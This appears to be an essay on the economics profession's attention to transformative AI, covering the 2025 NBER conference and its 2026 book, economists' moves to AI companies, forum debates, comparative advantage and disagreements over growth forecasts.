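Anton Korinek also turned to AI in 2015. According to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026), he had spent his early career on financial crises, but AI was improving quickly and he had just become a father. Before he joined the University of Virginia, he warned his future colleagues that he was shifting his research toward AI. They supported him, but his warning suggests the choice was unusual for an economist at the time.

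NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017 and published the papers as a book in 2019. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that the book dealt mainly with narrow systems that were good at specific tasks. But it included the growth model by Aghion and the two Joneses that later work on weak links builds on. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote the final chapter. He described the brain as a computer made of meat with "no magic there", and doubted that people could do much that computers would never learn.

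Over the next few years, much of the work on explosive growth came from outside economics departments. Tom Davidson wrote his long report for Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu were at Epoch AI when they wrote their 2023 paper. Academic publication has been slow. Phil Trammell and Korinek wrote their survey of growth models in 2020, and Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, lists a version of it as forthcoming in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

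By late 2024 some of these economists were trying to recruit others. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford University, called for faster research on AI's economic effects, just as companies and governments were speeding up their investment in the technology. It argued that waiting until the technology was fully developed could leave too little time to respond.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "Grand Challenges" for the field: growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, competition between countries, the flow of information, safety risks, human well-being, and the transition itself. The field is small, and most of the research the agenda proposes has not yet been done.

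### Are there fewer than a dozen?

At least 13 economists have published or circulated formal work that bears on transformative AI: Nordhaus, Aghion, Restrepo, Fernández-Villaverde, Korinek, Suh, Trammell, Halperin, Mazlish, Maresca, Tonetti, and Benjamin and Charles Jones. The 16 papers from the 2025 NBER conference have at least 28 authors, most of them economists. A writer on an internet forum about AI therefore underestimated the number in April 2026 when he or she claimed that "probably less than a dozen economists" were taking transformative AI seriously.

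Other forum members also objected. One thought the number was wrong by orders of magnitude. Another agreed that few economists publish technical papers on the subject but denied that the profession ignores the possibility, citing a June 2025 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

The article contains a chart of possible paths for US living standards, measured by GDP per person. On one path, AI makes the economy grow slightly faster than before. On another, a singularity sends living standards almost straight up. On a third, they drop to zero because humanity has died out. The article gives the two extreme paths little weight, but it is remarkable that a regional branch of the US central bank included human extinction at all.

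The chart is good evidence that economists at a cautious institution knew about these ideas and were willing to discuss them in public, but poor evidence that they were researching them, since they could draw a line falling to zero without a model. The forum writer's claim is also much more reasonable if it refers to economists who have made transformative AI their main subject. Most of the conference authors are known for other work and wrote about transformative AI because the organizers asked them to. There may be no more than a dozen or two specialists.

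Teaching is harder to assess. An undated forum post, *Why does AGI occur almost nowhere, not even just as a remark*, complains that economics classes barely mention AGI, although academics readily discuss climate targets for 2050 and China's economy in 30 years. This is one person's impression, but the comparison is good, because anyone who forecasts China's GDP in 2050 is making some assumption about AGI, usually that it won't matter.

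### The 2025 conference and the 2026 book

The conference took place at Stanford in September 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson opened it by telling participants that economists needed to "radically increase our attention to AI". He and the other organizers had asked the authors to "suspend disbelief", assume that transformative AI already existed, and work out what it would mean for their own specialties. They based this assumption on Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", which consists of millions of AI systems, each at least as capable as the brightest people in virtually every intellectual field and 10 to 100 times as fast.

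Agrawal and colleagues call the assignment deliberately ambitious and provocative. It was also practical, because it let experts write about AGI without knowing when it will arrive. An expert on taxation, for example, could ask how a government would raise money if hardly anyone earned a wage.

Even so, Cunningham observed that about half the papers in effect discussed existing AI. NBER published the resulting book, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, on September 4, 2026. The editors' summaries of its 16 chapters allow a rough check of his observation.

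| Kind of AI | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can do most intellectual work | 8 | AI "geniuses"; AI in research; how firms reorganize; wages; finding meaning without work; central planning; taxation; spending on AI safety |
| AI agents, either today's or much better ones | 2 | Agents as buyers and sellers; agents that make deals almost free |
| AI much like that of 2025 | 6 | Economic statistics; market power; which workers can adapt; algorithms that help people choose; algorithms in science; the quality of information |

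Cunningham's estimate is about right. Between six and eight of the 16 chapters could apply to existing AI with little change, depending on how one classifies the two about agents. If anything, the summaries may make the book look more futuristic than it is, because the editors had asked for chapters on transformative AI and had a reason to describe them as such.

The chapters in the top row follow the assignment closely. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig ask whether AI could process so much local information that central planning would work better than markets, which would overturn one of the best-known arguments in economics. Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose that governments should move from taxing wages to taxing consumption, and later tax AI systems directly. Charles Jones calculates how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. His baseline estimate is about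 16% of GDP a year, and he concludes that the right amount is probably more than 1%.

By contrast, *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) starts from the changes generative AI is already making to production, consumption and work, and from the weaknesses of current statistics. Another chapter identifies 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, who are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Both subjects are useful, but studying them doesn't require assuming AGI.

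The authors may still have followed their instructions, because some problems are much the same whether AI is weak or strong. If a few companies control the best models, they can overcharge customers in either case, and the harm grows as the models improve. A method for counting free chatbot advice in GDP would also be useful after AGI. But these economists had an invitation, a prestigious audience and explicit permission to speculate, and many still stayed close to the present. Lack of permission is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the literature is small.

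Few of the chapters are mainly about how fast the economy would grow. Benjamin Jones's chapter, which analyzes how much AI could speed up research, comes closest. The book therefore adds a lot to the literature on transformative AI but little to the literature on growth rates.

### What changed in 2026

*Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* (The Economist, June 2026) described a "gang" of economists who are convinced of AI's importance and are leading the study of its effects. The magazine found most academic economists "oddly uninterested" in AI and thought the field's center was moving away from universities.

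Becker, a colleague of Cunningham's at METR, reached a similar conclusion. He called the field "shallow", meaning that a good economist could make important contributions quickly, and wrote that "academia is dropping the ball". He exempted Charles Jones from this criticism, and said that tenured professors he knew at leading departments privately agreed with it. He argued that the best work now happens outside academia, citing Cunningham, Besiroglu and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who he thought might otherwise have had academic careers.

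Becker thinks the most important questions are when AI will sharply speed up AI research and how soon superintelligence would follow. He dismisses studies of "yesterday's AI" as secondary. By his standard, an economist who spends five years measuring how chatbots affect call centers would contribute almost nothing, although nearly every forecast of AI's effect on growth uses that kind of measurement.

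Several of the leading academics have also moved to AI companies. Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia as head of Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic, according to the university's business school (UVA Darden, 2026). Charles Jones joined Anthropic from Stanford. Alex Imas temporarily left the University of Chicago for Google DeepMind, and was its Director of AGI Economics when he appeared on Patel's podcast with Trammell, who now heads economics at Epoch. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, is on leave from Duke University.

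Central banks have taken an interest too. Korinek gave a keynote lecture on transformative AI at the Bank of England in June. Much of it covered topics far from ordinary central banking, such as AI that trains better versions of itself and how governments could distribute income that no longer comes from work. He also considered what would happen to interest rates if machines could do everything. The normal real rate would then equal the output of a dollar of capital minus depreciation, as in the AK model. With output of 70 cents and depreciation of 5%, the real interest rate would be 65%.

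Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh appointed Charles Jones to co-lead an advisory group on how AI and other technologies affect productivity and jobs, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. The group is one of five that Warsh set up to review the central bank's work. Anthropic pays Jones while he advises the Fed, though the company says he serves as an independent expert.

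The largest public show of concern came on July 13, when more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a short statement organized by Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the signers warned that AI could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and much faster. They called for more research and for policies that steer AI toward complementing people. Two days later, the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures.

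Axios (2026) attributes the wide agreement to "tight and vague" wording: AI "may" become radically more powerful over the next ten years, which "could" change the economy. Someone who thinks this has a 5% chance of happening can sign as easily as someone who thinks it is nearly certain. The later signers include technology executives such as Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt, so the total overstates the number of economists who signed.

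Daron Acemoglu signed even though his growth forecast is the lowest of all, and signing didn't require him to change it. He objects to AGI as a goal because he thinks it amounts to a plan for pushing people out of meaningful work, and he wants companies to build AI that helps workers instead. He has, however, become more worried about near-term disruption, according to *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

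John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution disagreed with the signers. He asked how policymakers could build incentives and institutions to steer AI "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. His complaint is about regulation, and he accepts that AI might have big effects. He also has a point about how little is known, because the signers wanted governments to act while economists did the research, and there isn't much research so far.

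The statement does show that a well-known economist can now talk about a transformation larger than the industrial revolution without looking foolish. This matters for younger researchers, who depend on senior colleagues for jobs and promotion. But papers can take years to write, so any effect on the literature will appear only later.

Korinek's role is another reason to be cautious about how far the field has grown. He co-wrote the main survey of growth models, the research agenda and the paper on automating AI research. He also helped organize the conference, edit the book and launch the statement, and he leads the work on Anthropic's scenarios. His Bank of England slides refer to work he has written with nine different co-authors. He has clearly brought people into the subject, but the field is still small if one person does so much of the work.

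### Company jobs and company money

Economists who have joined AI companies get higher pay, computing power, data that outsiders can't see, and possibly stock options. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, also reports worries about how these jobs will affect what they study and publish. Nobody quoted in the article accuses Jones, Korinek or Imas of changing a result.

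Brad Carson, a former university president who chairs a political fund supported by Anthropic and employees of leading AI companies, has made the most direct allegation. He said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in tech wouldn't let them publish. He declined to name the companies, so nobody can check the claim. But it is plausible, because former employees of social media companies have made similar allegations about research showing harm to users.

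Companies may also influence people they haven't hired. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at Harvard, said that most of the people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of working for Anthropic one day. A doctoral student in that position might, without anyone knowing, avoid a topic that would annoy a future employer.

Such pressure could push the forecasts in either direction. AI companies gain from predictions of very fast growth, which help justify their enormous investments, but predictions of mass unemployment invite regulation. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team until May 2026, said that companies sometimes dwell on a future in which AI replaces every worker and pay less attention to effects such as worse jobs. If she is right, company funding may lead to more research on AGI, but on a narrower range of questions.

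Mishkin also doubts that the companies' private data are as valuable as people assume. An economist can't tell from records of a worker's conversations with a chatbot whether the employer is about to replace that worker. The economist would have to watch the employer redesign its procedures, which an academic could do just as well.

Some university research also gets money from the industry. The NBER program behind the transformative AI conference gets its funding from the Sloan Foundation, an independent charity, and from Microsoft. NBER also lists a grant to Brynjolfsson and Karen Dynan of Harvard from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Such funding is ordinary, and it leaves authors much freer than they would be if an employer reviewed each paper.

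The field's small size makes the problem worse. Molly Kinder, who runs an organization that studies AI's effects on workers, told Tiku that there "isn't an endless bench" of experts who know the technology well and have the public's trust. Anthropic and Google hired three of them within about three months. If there are only a dozen or two specialists in the economics of transformative AI, those hires leave noticeably fewer outsiders to check the companies' forecasts.

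## Why economists have paid AGI little attention

No one seems to have surveyed economists about why they don't study AGI. The available explanations come from economists' own remarks, from people who have argued with them at conferences, and from critics on internet forums. Some are supported by decent evidence, while others are guesses about what other people think. Even a correct explanation wouldn't show that economists are wrong about AGI, because someone can avoid a subject out of embarrassment and still be right that it has little substance.

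### What economists told Cunningham

At workshops in 2025, Tom Cunningham heard four reasons why economists pay little attention to AGI. Some economists doubted that AI would improve quickly. Others preferred to study AI that already exists, thought superhuman AI was formally uninteresting, or worried about looking credulous.

Economists have publicly expressed doubt about AI progress. When the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked whether AI would substantially raise growth within ten years, Daron Acemoglu replied that this would require productive applications, and that "these aren't around yet". Even if AI became much better, he added, complex organizations would need time to adopt it. The Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists, asked its fellows how AI would affect their profession. According to a column from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, almost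 90% thought it likely that little would change in how economists do and publish research. The column points out that most of the fellows have tenure and so have little to fear. Some may also have been thinking about journals, which change slowly whatever AI can do.

Economists who doubt that AGI is coming have a respectable reason to ignore it. One contributor to the forum thread *Why does AGI occur almost nowhere, not even just as a remark* compares it with fusion power, which would also change a lot but is rarely central to economic debates because it doesn't exist yet. The comparison understates the stakes, since AGI could change the value of human work, whereas fusion would make electricity cheaper. But doubt about AI can't fully explain the lack of attention, because Charles Jones expects AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly and still forecasts only modest effects on growth in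 the medium term, as Conversable Economist notes.

Economists tend to write about existing AI. At least six of the 16 chapters in the 2026 book on transformative AI are about systems much like those of 2025, even though the editors had asked for something else. Economists can defend this choice because hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, and other researchers can check findings about them. But the findings go out of date quickly. An experiment can take a year to run and another two to publish, by which time the model it tested may be several generations old.

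Even the current exposure of jobs to AI is hard to measure. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of it. They differed most for the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing.

A growth model helps explain the complaint that superhuman AI is formally uninteresting. Economic models are mostly about trade-offs, such as whether a firm should hire a worker or buy a machine. If machines can do everything, that trade-off disappears, and the model reduces to the AK equation, in which output is a constant times capital. One forum commenter similarly argued that because economics is about allocating scarce resources, economists have nothing to say about a world in which everyone is dead, and can only speculate about one in which intellectual work is no longer scarce.

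The weakest of the four reasons is that AGI would end scarcity and leave economists little to study. Computing power, energy and land would still be scarce, and Pascual Restrepo's results about wages after AGI come entirely from the scarcity of computing. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood found plenty to analyze in how a government would raise revenue without wages to tax. The complaint is fairer if it is only about the period after machines can do all jobs, because the years in which they can do half of them are harder to model and more interesting.

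The fear of looking credulous is hard to measure because people who feel it have a reason to hide it. The best evidence is indirect, such as the tenured professors who privately agree with Becker. He urges economists to speak up even if colleagues think they are cranks. He hopes for a "preference cascade", in which a few people state an unpopular view and others who had kept quiet because they thought they were alone join in. The July 2026 statement on AI looks a little like such a cascade, though its cautious wording makes it weak evidence of how many economists privately expect AGI.

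The incentives do support Becker's suggestion. A young economist who spends five years on AGI and turns out to be wrong may not get a permanent job. Ignoring AGI is a smaller career risk, because if that turns out to be wrong, most other economists will have made the same mistake.

### Habits of the profession

Economists are used to steady growth. When Karger and colleagues collected economists' reasons for their forecasts, several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Some also expected an aging population, trade wars and political instability to offset part of AI's contribution, so economists can forecast low growth and still expect AI to contribute substantially.

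In the 2023 Asterisk debate, Tamay Besiroglu answered the argument from precedent by looking further back in history. Growth is much faster now than before the industrial revolution, and early farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers had, so in his view acceleration is closer to the historical norm than steady growth is. But the figures for the past 150 years are far more reliable than any estimate for 10,000 years ago. The economist Matt Clancy, who argued the other side, warned that a model becomes less trustworthy the further it is taken from the conditions it was built to explain. His warning applies equally to models of explosive growth and to projections that the 2% trend will continue once AI can do most jobs.

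The precedent of steady growth explains economists' low forecasts well, but it explains their neglect of AGI less well, unless they treat steady growth as a law and so see nothing to investigate. In the forum thread, a psychologist who spent four years in an economics department claimed that economists do treat it as a law, and that journals usually reject papers that challenge it. Another participant called this a caricature, and neither offered data.

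The idea that economists prefer questions that data can answer has more support. A third participant in the thread believed that all but perhaps one of the recent articles in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, were empirical, and asked where anyone would find data on the effect of a treatment that hasn't happened. The count was casual, but few economists would dispute the trend toward empirical work. Younger researchers build careers on studies that isolate cause and effect, and nobody can run such a study on AGI.

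Climate economics is an exception to this habit. William Nordhaus won his Nobel prize for models that run far into the future, and economists regularly estimate the damage from temperatures that no modern economy has experienced. Another participant suggests that they can do this because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, provides projections they can take as given. AI has no source of forecasts with the same authority, so an economist who writes about AGI has to defend a technical prediction first. This explanation is conjecture, but it is plausible, and it fits the 2025 conference, where the organizers told authors to assume that transformative AI existed.

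Economists also tend to follow the rule that "it takes a model to beat a model", which Coey quotes with some sympathy. A technologist's claim that AI will get around bottlenecks doesn't count for much with growth economists until someone writes it as an equation and chooses the parameters. The rule filters out many vague claims, but it also gives little weight to the last three to five years, when AI changed most, because economists usually choose parameters to fit decades of data.

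Publication in economics is slow. Decker, in *The Economist As Reporter*, admires a study of fraud in an energy-saving program but regrets that it came out long after anyone could act on it, since its data were from 2009 to 2012. Nordhaus's paper on the singularity took six years to get from first draft to journal. One economics professor has described trying to publish a paper, written with a colleague, on growth and the risk of human extinction from AI. Editors rejected it seven times without sending it to reviewers. When reviewers did see it, they objected that its probabilities were subjective and had no empirical support, which is hard to avoid with an event that can happen only once. *Economic Modelling* eventually published it.

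Good economics journals reject most of what they receive, so seven rejections are not as bad as they sound. Slow journals also can't explain why there are so few working papers, which economists can post as soon as they finish writing. Transformative AI is probably the subject of only 1 or 2% of the NBER's working papers. Slow publication may still discourage economists from starting work on the topic, particularly if they need publications to get tenure.

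Finally, past false alarms may have made economists skeptical of AGI. For two centuries people have predicted that machines would cause lasting mass unemployment, and economists have replied, correctly so far, that new jobs would replace the old ones. One economist on a forum thinks his colleagues are so proud of this record that they struggle to see how AI might be different. Wladawsky-Berger quotes a 2026 New York Times article in which Ben Casselman describes economists' earlier attitude to AI as "skepticism bordering on dismissiveness". This attitude is well documented, but it is a guess that past false alarms caused it. The record is a good reason to be skeptical of similar predictions, but it covers only machines that could do some tasks and not others.

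### Does economics training make people worse at thinking about AGI?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, blames economists' training. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), he argues that textbook ideas that work well for most purposes mislead people about AGI.

The most important of these is the division of inputs into labor, which means people, and capital, which means the things people use. An economist who hears that AI will automate work may therefore picture an excavator, which somebody has to buy, find a job for and operate. Byrnes uses AGI to mean chips, software and robots that can do by themselves what ambitious adults do, such as start a company, carry out research or learn a new trade. Such a system could look for its own work. It would be more like a large group of new workers than a better excavator, except that companies could copy these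 workers.

Whether AI needs a human operator affects wages as well as growth. More excavators make drivers more valuable because each driver has a better machine, but AI workers that need no driver compete with the drivers.

This mistake doesn't appear in formal growth theory. In the AK model, "capital" does every job and builds more capital, which makes it equivalent to workers who copy themselves. Epoch AI notes that the same idea drives explosive growth in a range of standard models. Byrnes is criticizing how economists instinctively think about the subject before they write down a model. One economics professor who agrees with him has proposed dividing inputs differently, into physical work and information processing, regardless of who or what does them.

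Moll and Imas argue that adding AI to the economy is different from adding a million people. They are right about the AI of 2026. An agent can finish a day's programming, but it can't take over from a site manager or a nurse, as a qualified person could. Byrnes is writing about AI that nobody has built yet, so the two claims are compatible. It is a mistake for an economist to use today's AI to argue about the kind Byrnes describes, or for an insider to use that kind to argue about today's AI.

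Byrnes also disputes the idea that markets settle at a stable price. He combines two standard findings. A larger population doesn't run out of work, because the newcomers also create demand and start businesses, and many products get cheaper as firms make more of them. Suppose an AI worker costs $50,000 a year to build and run, and earns $60,000. If doubling the number of AI workers cuts the cost by 20%, to $40,000, and earnings stay the same, the profit on each one doubles. Firms then have a stronger reason to make more, so the price never settles.

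Economists on the forum replied that a market can balance supply and demand every day while both keep growing, as happens in any growth model. They also doubted that costs would keep falling, since chips and electricity could become scarce. Byrnes expects AI to design solutions to most shortages. The feedback loop he describes is real, but growth economists already know about it, and its speed would depend on those shortages.

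Byrnes also objects to GDP as a measure of change. If a new technology is very cheap while regulation keeps housing and medicine expensive, GDP may grow slowly even as life changes radically. Many economists would partly accept this. One reply was that AI couldn't transform most industries without visibly affecting real GDP. But if Byrnes is right, low GDP forecasts are weaker evidence that economists dismiss AGI than critics usually assume.

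Finally, Byrnes argues that economics courses teach that both sides gain from trade, but someone strong enough can sometimes gain more by killing the other side and taking its property. He thinks people who have learned to see AI as capital stop asking what it would want and who could stop it. Introductory courses do take property rights for granted. But Charles Jones, a conventional growth theorist, has calculated how much to spend on preventing AI from killing everyone, so economics training doesn't make it impossible to consider the danger.

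The title of Byrnes's post is a causal claim, and he has little evidence for it beyond conversations with economists and a handful of their public statements. One of his better examples is Acemoglu's ten-year forecast, which assumes without discussion that no method will go far beyond current language models, even though such models didn't exist ten years earlier. But this doesn't show that economics led Acemoglu to make that assumption. A proper test would be to survey economics students about AGI before and after their degrees, and compare them with students of physics or law.

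The most common reply to Byrnes was that doubt about superintelligence in the next decade or so is normal across academia. One contributor to the forum thread said that AGI is a minority concern in computer science too. If computer scientists are as skeptical as economists, economics textbooks can't be the main cause of the skepticism. Byrnes answers that people already plan for the climate of 2050 and 2100, so anyone who truly expected superintelligence within 50 years would already treat it as enormously important. He therefore doesn't think the date is the real disagreement. He also concedes that economists are no more to blame than other groups. Extensive economics training hasn't stopped Korinek from taking AGI seriously, since Cole reports his warning that full automation of AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

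### Comparative advantage

Economists often reassure people about AI with the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Under this theory, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The gains depend on how much of one thing each party gives up to make another.

Suppose an hour of computing and an hour of a person's work can produce the following:

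| | Contracts per hour | Product descriptions per hour | Contracts given up for each description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Person | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but the person gives up fewer contracts for each description she writes. If she writes four descriptions, she frees six minutes of computing, in which the AI can draft two more contracts. If she had drafted contracts instead, she would have finished only one in the same time. It therefore makes sense to employ her, even though the AI is ten times as fast at her best job.

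The theory doesn't determine what she will earn. As in Restrepo's model, nobody will pay her more for an hour's work than the cost of the computing it saves. If computing costs $200 an hour, that limit is $20. If companies build so many data centers that the price falls to $2, the limit is 20 cents, though her comparative advantage is the same. Better software would lower the limit further by reducing the computing needed for each description.

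Ricardo's theory takes the supply of workers on each side as given, which is reasonable for England and Portugal but much less so for AI, because companies can make more of it. Comparative advantage protects wages only as long as computing power is scarce enough to be expensive. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something after tractors arrived, but farmers stopped keeping them once their work was worth less than their feed.

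A low money wage doesn't necessarily mean a low standard of living. If everything AI makes also becomes a hundred times cheaper, 20 cents will buy as much of it as $20 did before. Rent wouldn't fall as much, because AI can't copy land. People would also keep better-paid work where customers insist on a human or machines still can't do the job, but that protection comes from people's tastes or the limits of AI, not from comparative advantage.

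*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on history instead, arguing that workers have received a constant share of income for more than 200 years, through every earlier wave of automation. This pattern has weakened in the US since 2000, as capital's share of business income has grown. Besides, a stable share requires new tasks for people to appear about as fast as machines take over old ones, and AGI by definition could do nearly all of the new cognitive tasks too.

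### What economists say about AI insiders

The economists Moll and Imas suggest three reasons why people at AI companies expect such fast growth. The main one is that insiders extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. They add that some may be engaging in motivated reasoning, and that others may be swayed by the elegance of growth theory's mathematics.

An AI researcher whose company writes most of its code with AI sees work speed up every few months, but few people work like that. *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, lists economic ideas that people in technology ought to know. One is that productivity gains in an industry raise national productivity only in proportion to the industry's size. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so a 20% rise in its productivity would raise national productivity by about 0.4%.

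The explanation is plausible, and one could test it by checking whether insiders who have worked in hospitals or construction give lower forecasts. Nobody seems to have done so. The explanation also applies to economists, most of whom work in universities and still publish papers in a 50-year-old way.

Forecasters' motives are harder to assess. People with shares in AI companies gain if investors expect enormous growth, which may bias their beliefs. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of one of those companies, forecast in 2025 that growth would be just 3 to 5% a year, and many of the most optimistic forecasts come from people outside the companies. Imas has worked for Google DeepMind, and Moll has bet money against explosive growth, so one could accuse them of bias too.

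Some of the most extreme growth numbers may come from an attraction to elegant mathematics. But economists built most of these growth models, and at least one model builder, Ege Erdil, doesn't treat his own model's output as a forecast.

Cunningham thinks AI insiders underrate frictions, the ordinary obstacles that slow the spread of a technology. Some insiders don't think there are many. In *AI in 2040*, a conversation between two Epoch AI researchers, one says that AI is spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the expected roadblocks haven't appeared so far. That is true of the number of users but much less true of how firms work, since most still use AI lightly and have noticed no effect on their productivity.

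In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle writes that nearly all economic studies of AI are about how much more people could produce, and few are about what the extra production would be for. Growth depends on meeting needs and wants. Forecasts that start with the supply of AI, including most of those by economists, tend to assume that there will be enough demand.

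### Why the arguments change few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and 80 AI experts. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially put the probability at 5%, and the median expert put it at 25%. The two groups then read each other's arguments and could win prizes for predicting what the other side would say. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the experts' was still 25%.

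The institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarize the other side's case to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), which recounts these experiments, suggests that people stay near their initial beliefs because the arguments are weak, and that they are right to do so. For example, suppose two people hear evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Someone who gave explosive growth a 5% chance should move to just under 10%, and someone who gave it 25% should move to 40%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to about 30.

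This explanation doesn't require anyone to be cowardly, greedy or badly taught. However, the superforecasters weren't a sample of economists, and the tournament took place before most of the evidence about modern AI was available.

### How each side's judgment looks after 2026

AI's progress has been much closer to what insiders expected than to what skeptical economists did. In Epoch AI's conversation, one researcher said it wouldn't be very surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers from 1859, within five years. AI proved it in November 2026. Economists who treated such forecasts as science fiction were wrong, and those who assumed that AI would stay near its 2023 level were much further off.

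Acemoglu has changed his emphasis. He told *AI & Tech Brief* (Guggenheim 2026) that AI is likely to displace 10% of jobs within a decade. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), he says there is no doubt that current models have impressive capabilities, but he suspects that AI companies are creating "distorted intelligence", which will malfunction more often as people demand more of it. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replies that AI could be both superintelligent and distorted, which is what AI safety researchers have feared all along. The argument has moved from whether AI systems are capable to whether very capable ones are reliable.

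The economy has so far behaved more as economists expected, with US labor productivity growing at close to its long-run average rate. Researchers can find effects only in small groups. According to Lichtenberg, a dashboard by Erik Brynjolfsson and the payroll company ADP shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI shrinking by more than 4% a year, while the labor market as a whole looks calm. This calm counts against anyone who expected capable AI to transform the economy almost immediately, but it doesn't refute the insiders, few of whom made growth forecasts for 2026 itself.

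AI could have large effects on jobs without causing fast growth. If the jobs Acemoglu expects AI to displace account for 10% of GDP, and AI cuts their costs by the same 15.4% as in his original calculation, TFP rises by only 1.5% over the decade. He could therefore worry much more about workers than he did in 2024 and still forecast growth near the bottom of the range.

Jones, Moll and Imas are among the forecasters who look best at the moment, because they separated the question of how quickly AI would improve from how quickly the economy would respond. They expected very fast progress in AI and a slow economic response. Their reason for expecting modest growth also holds up better than Acemoglu's original one. His forecast was low largely because he thought AI would be worth using only for tasks that make up less than 5% of GDP. Given what AI can do in late 2026, a low forecast for the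 2030s has to depend mainly on slow adoption and on the work that machines still can't do. Economists know a lot about how slowly firms adopted electric motors and computers, but much less about how quickly they will adopt a technology that can help install itself.
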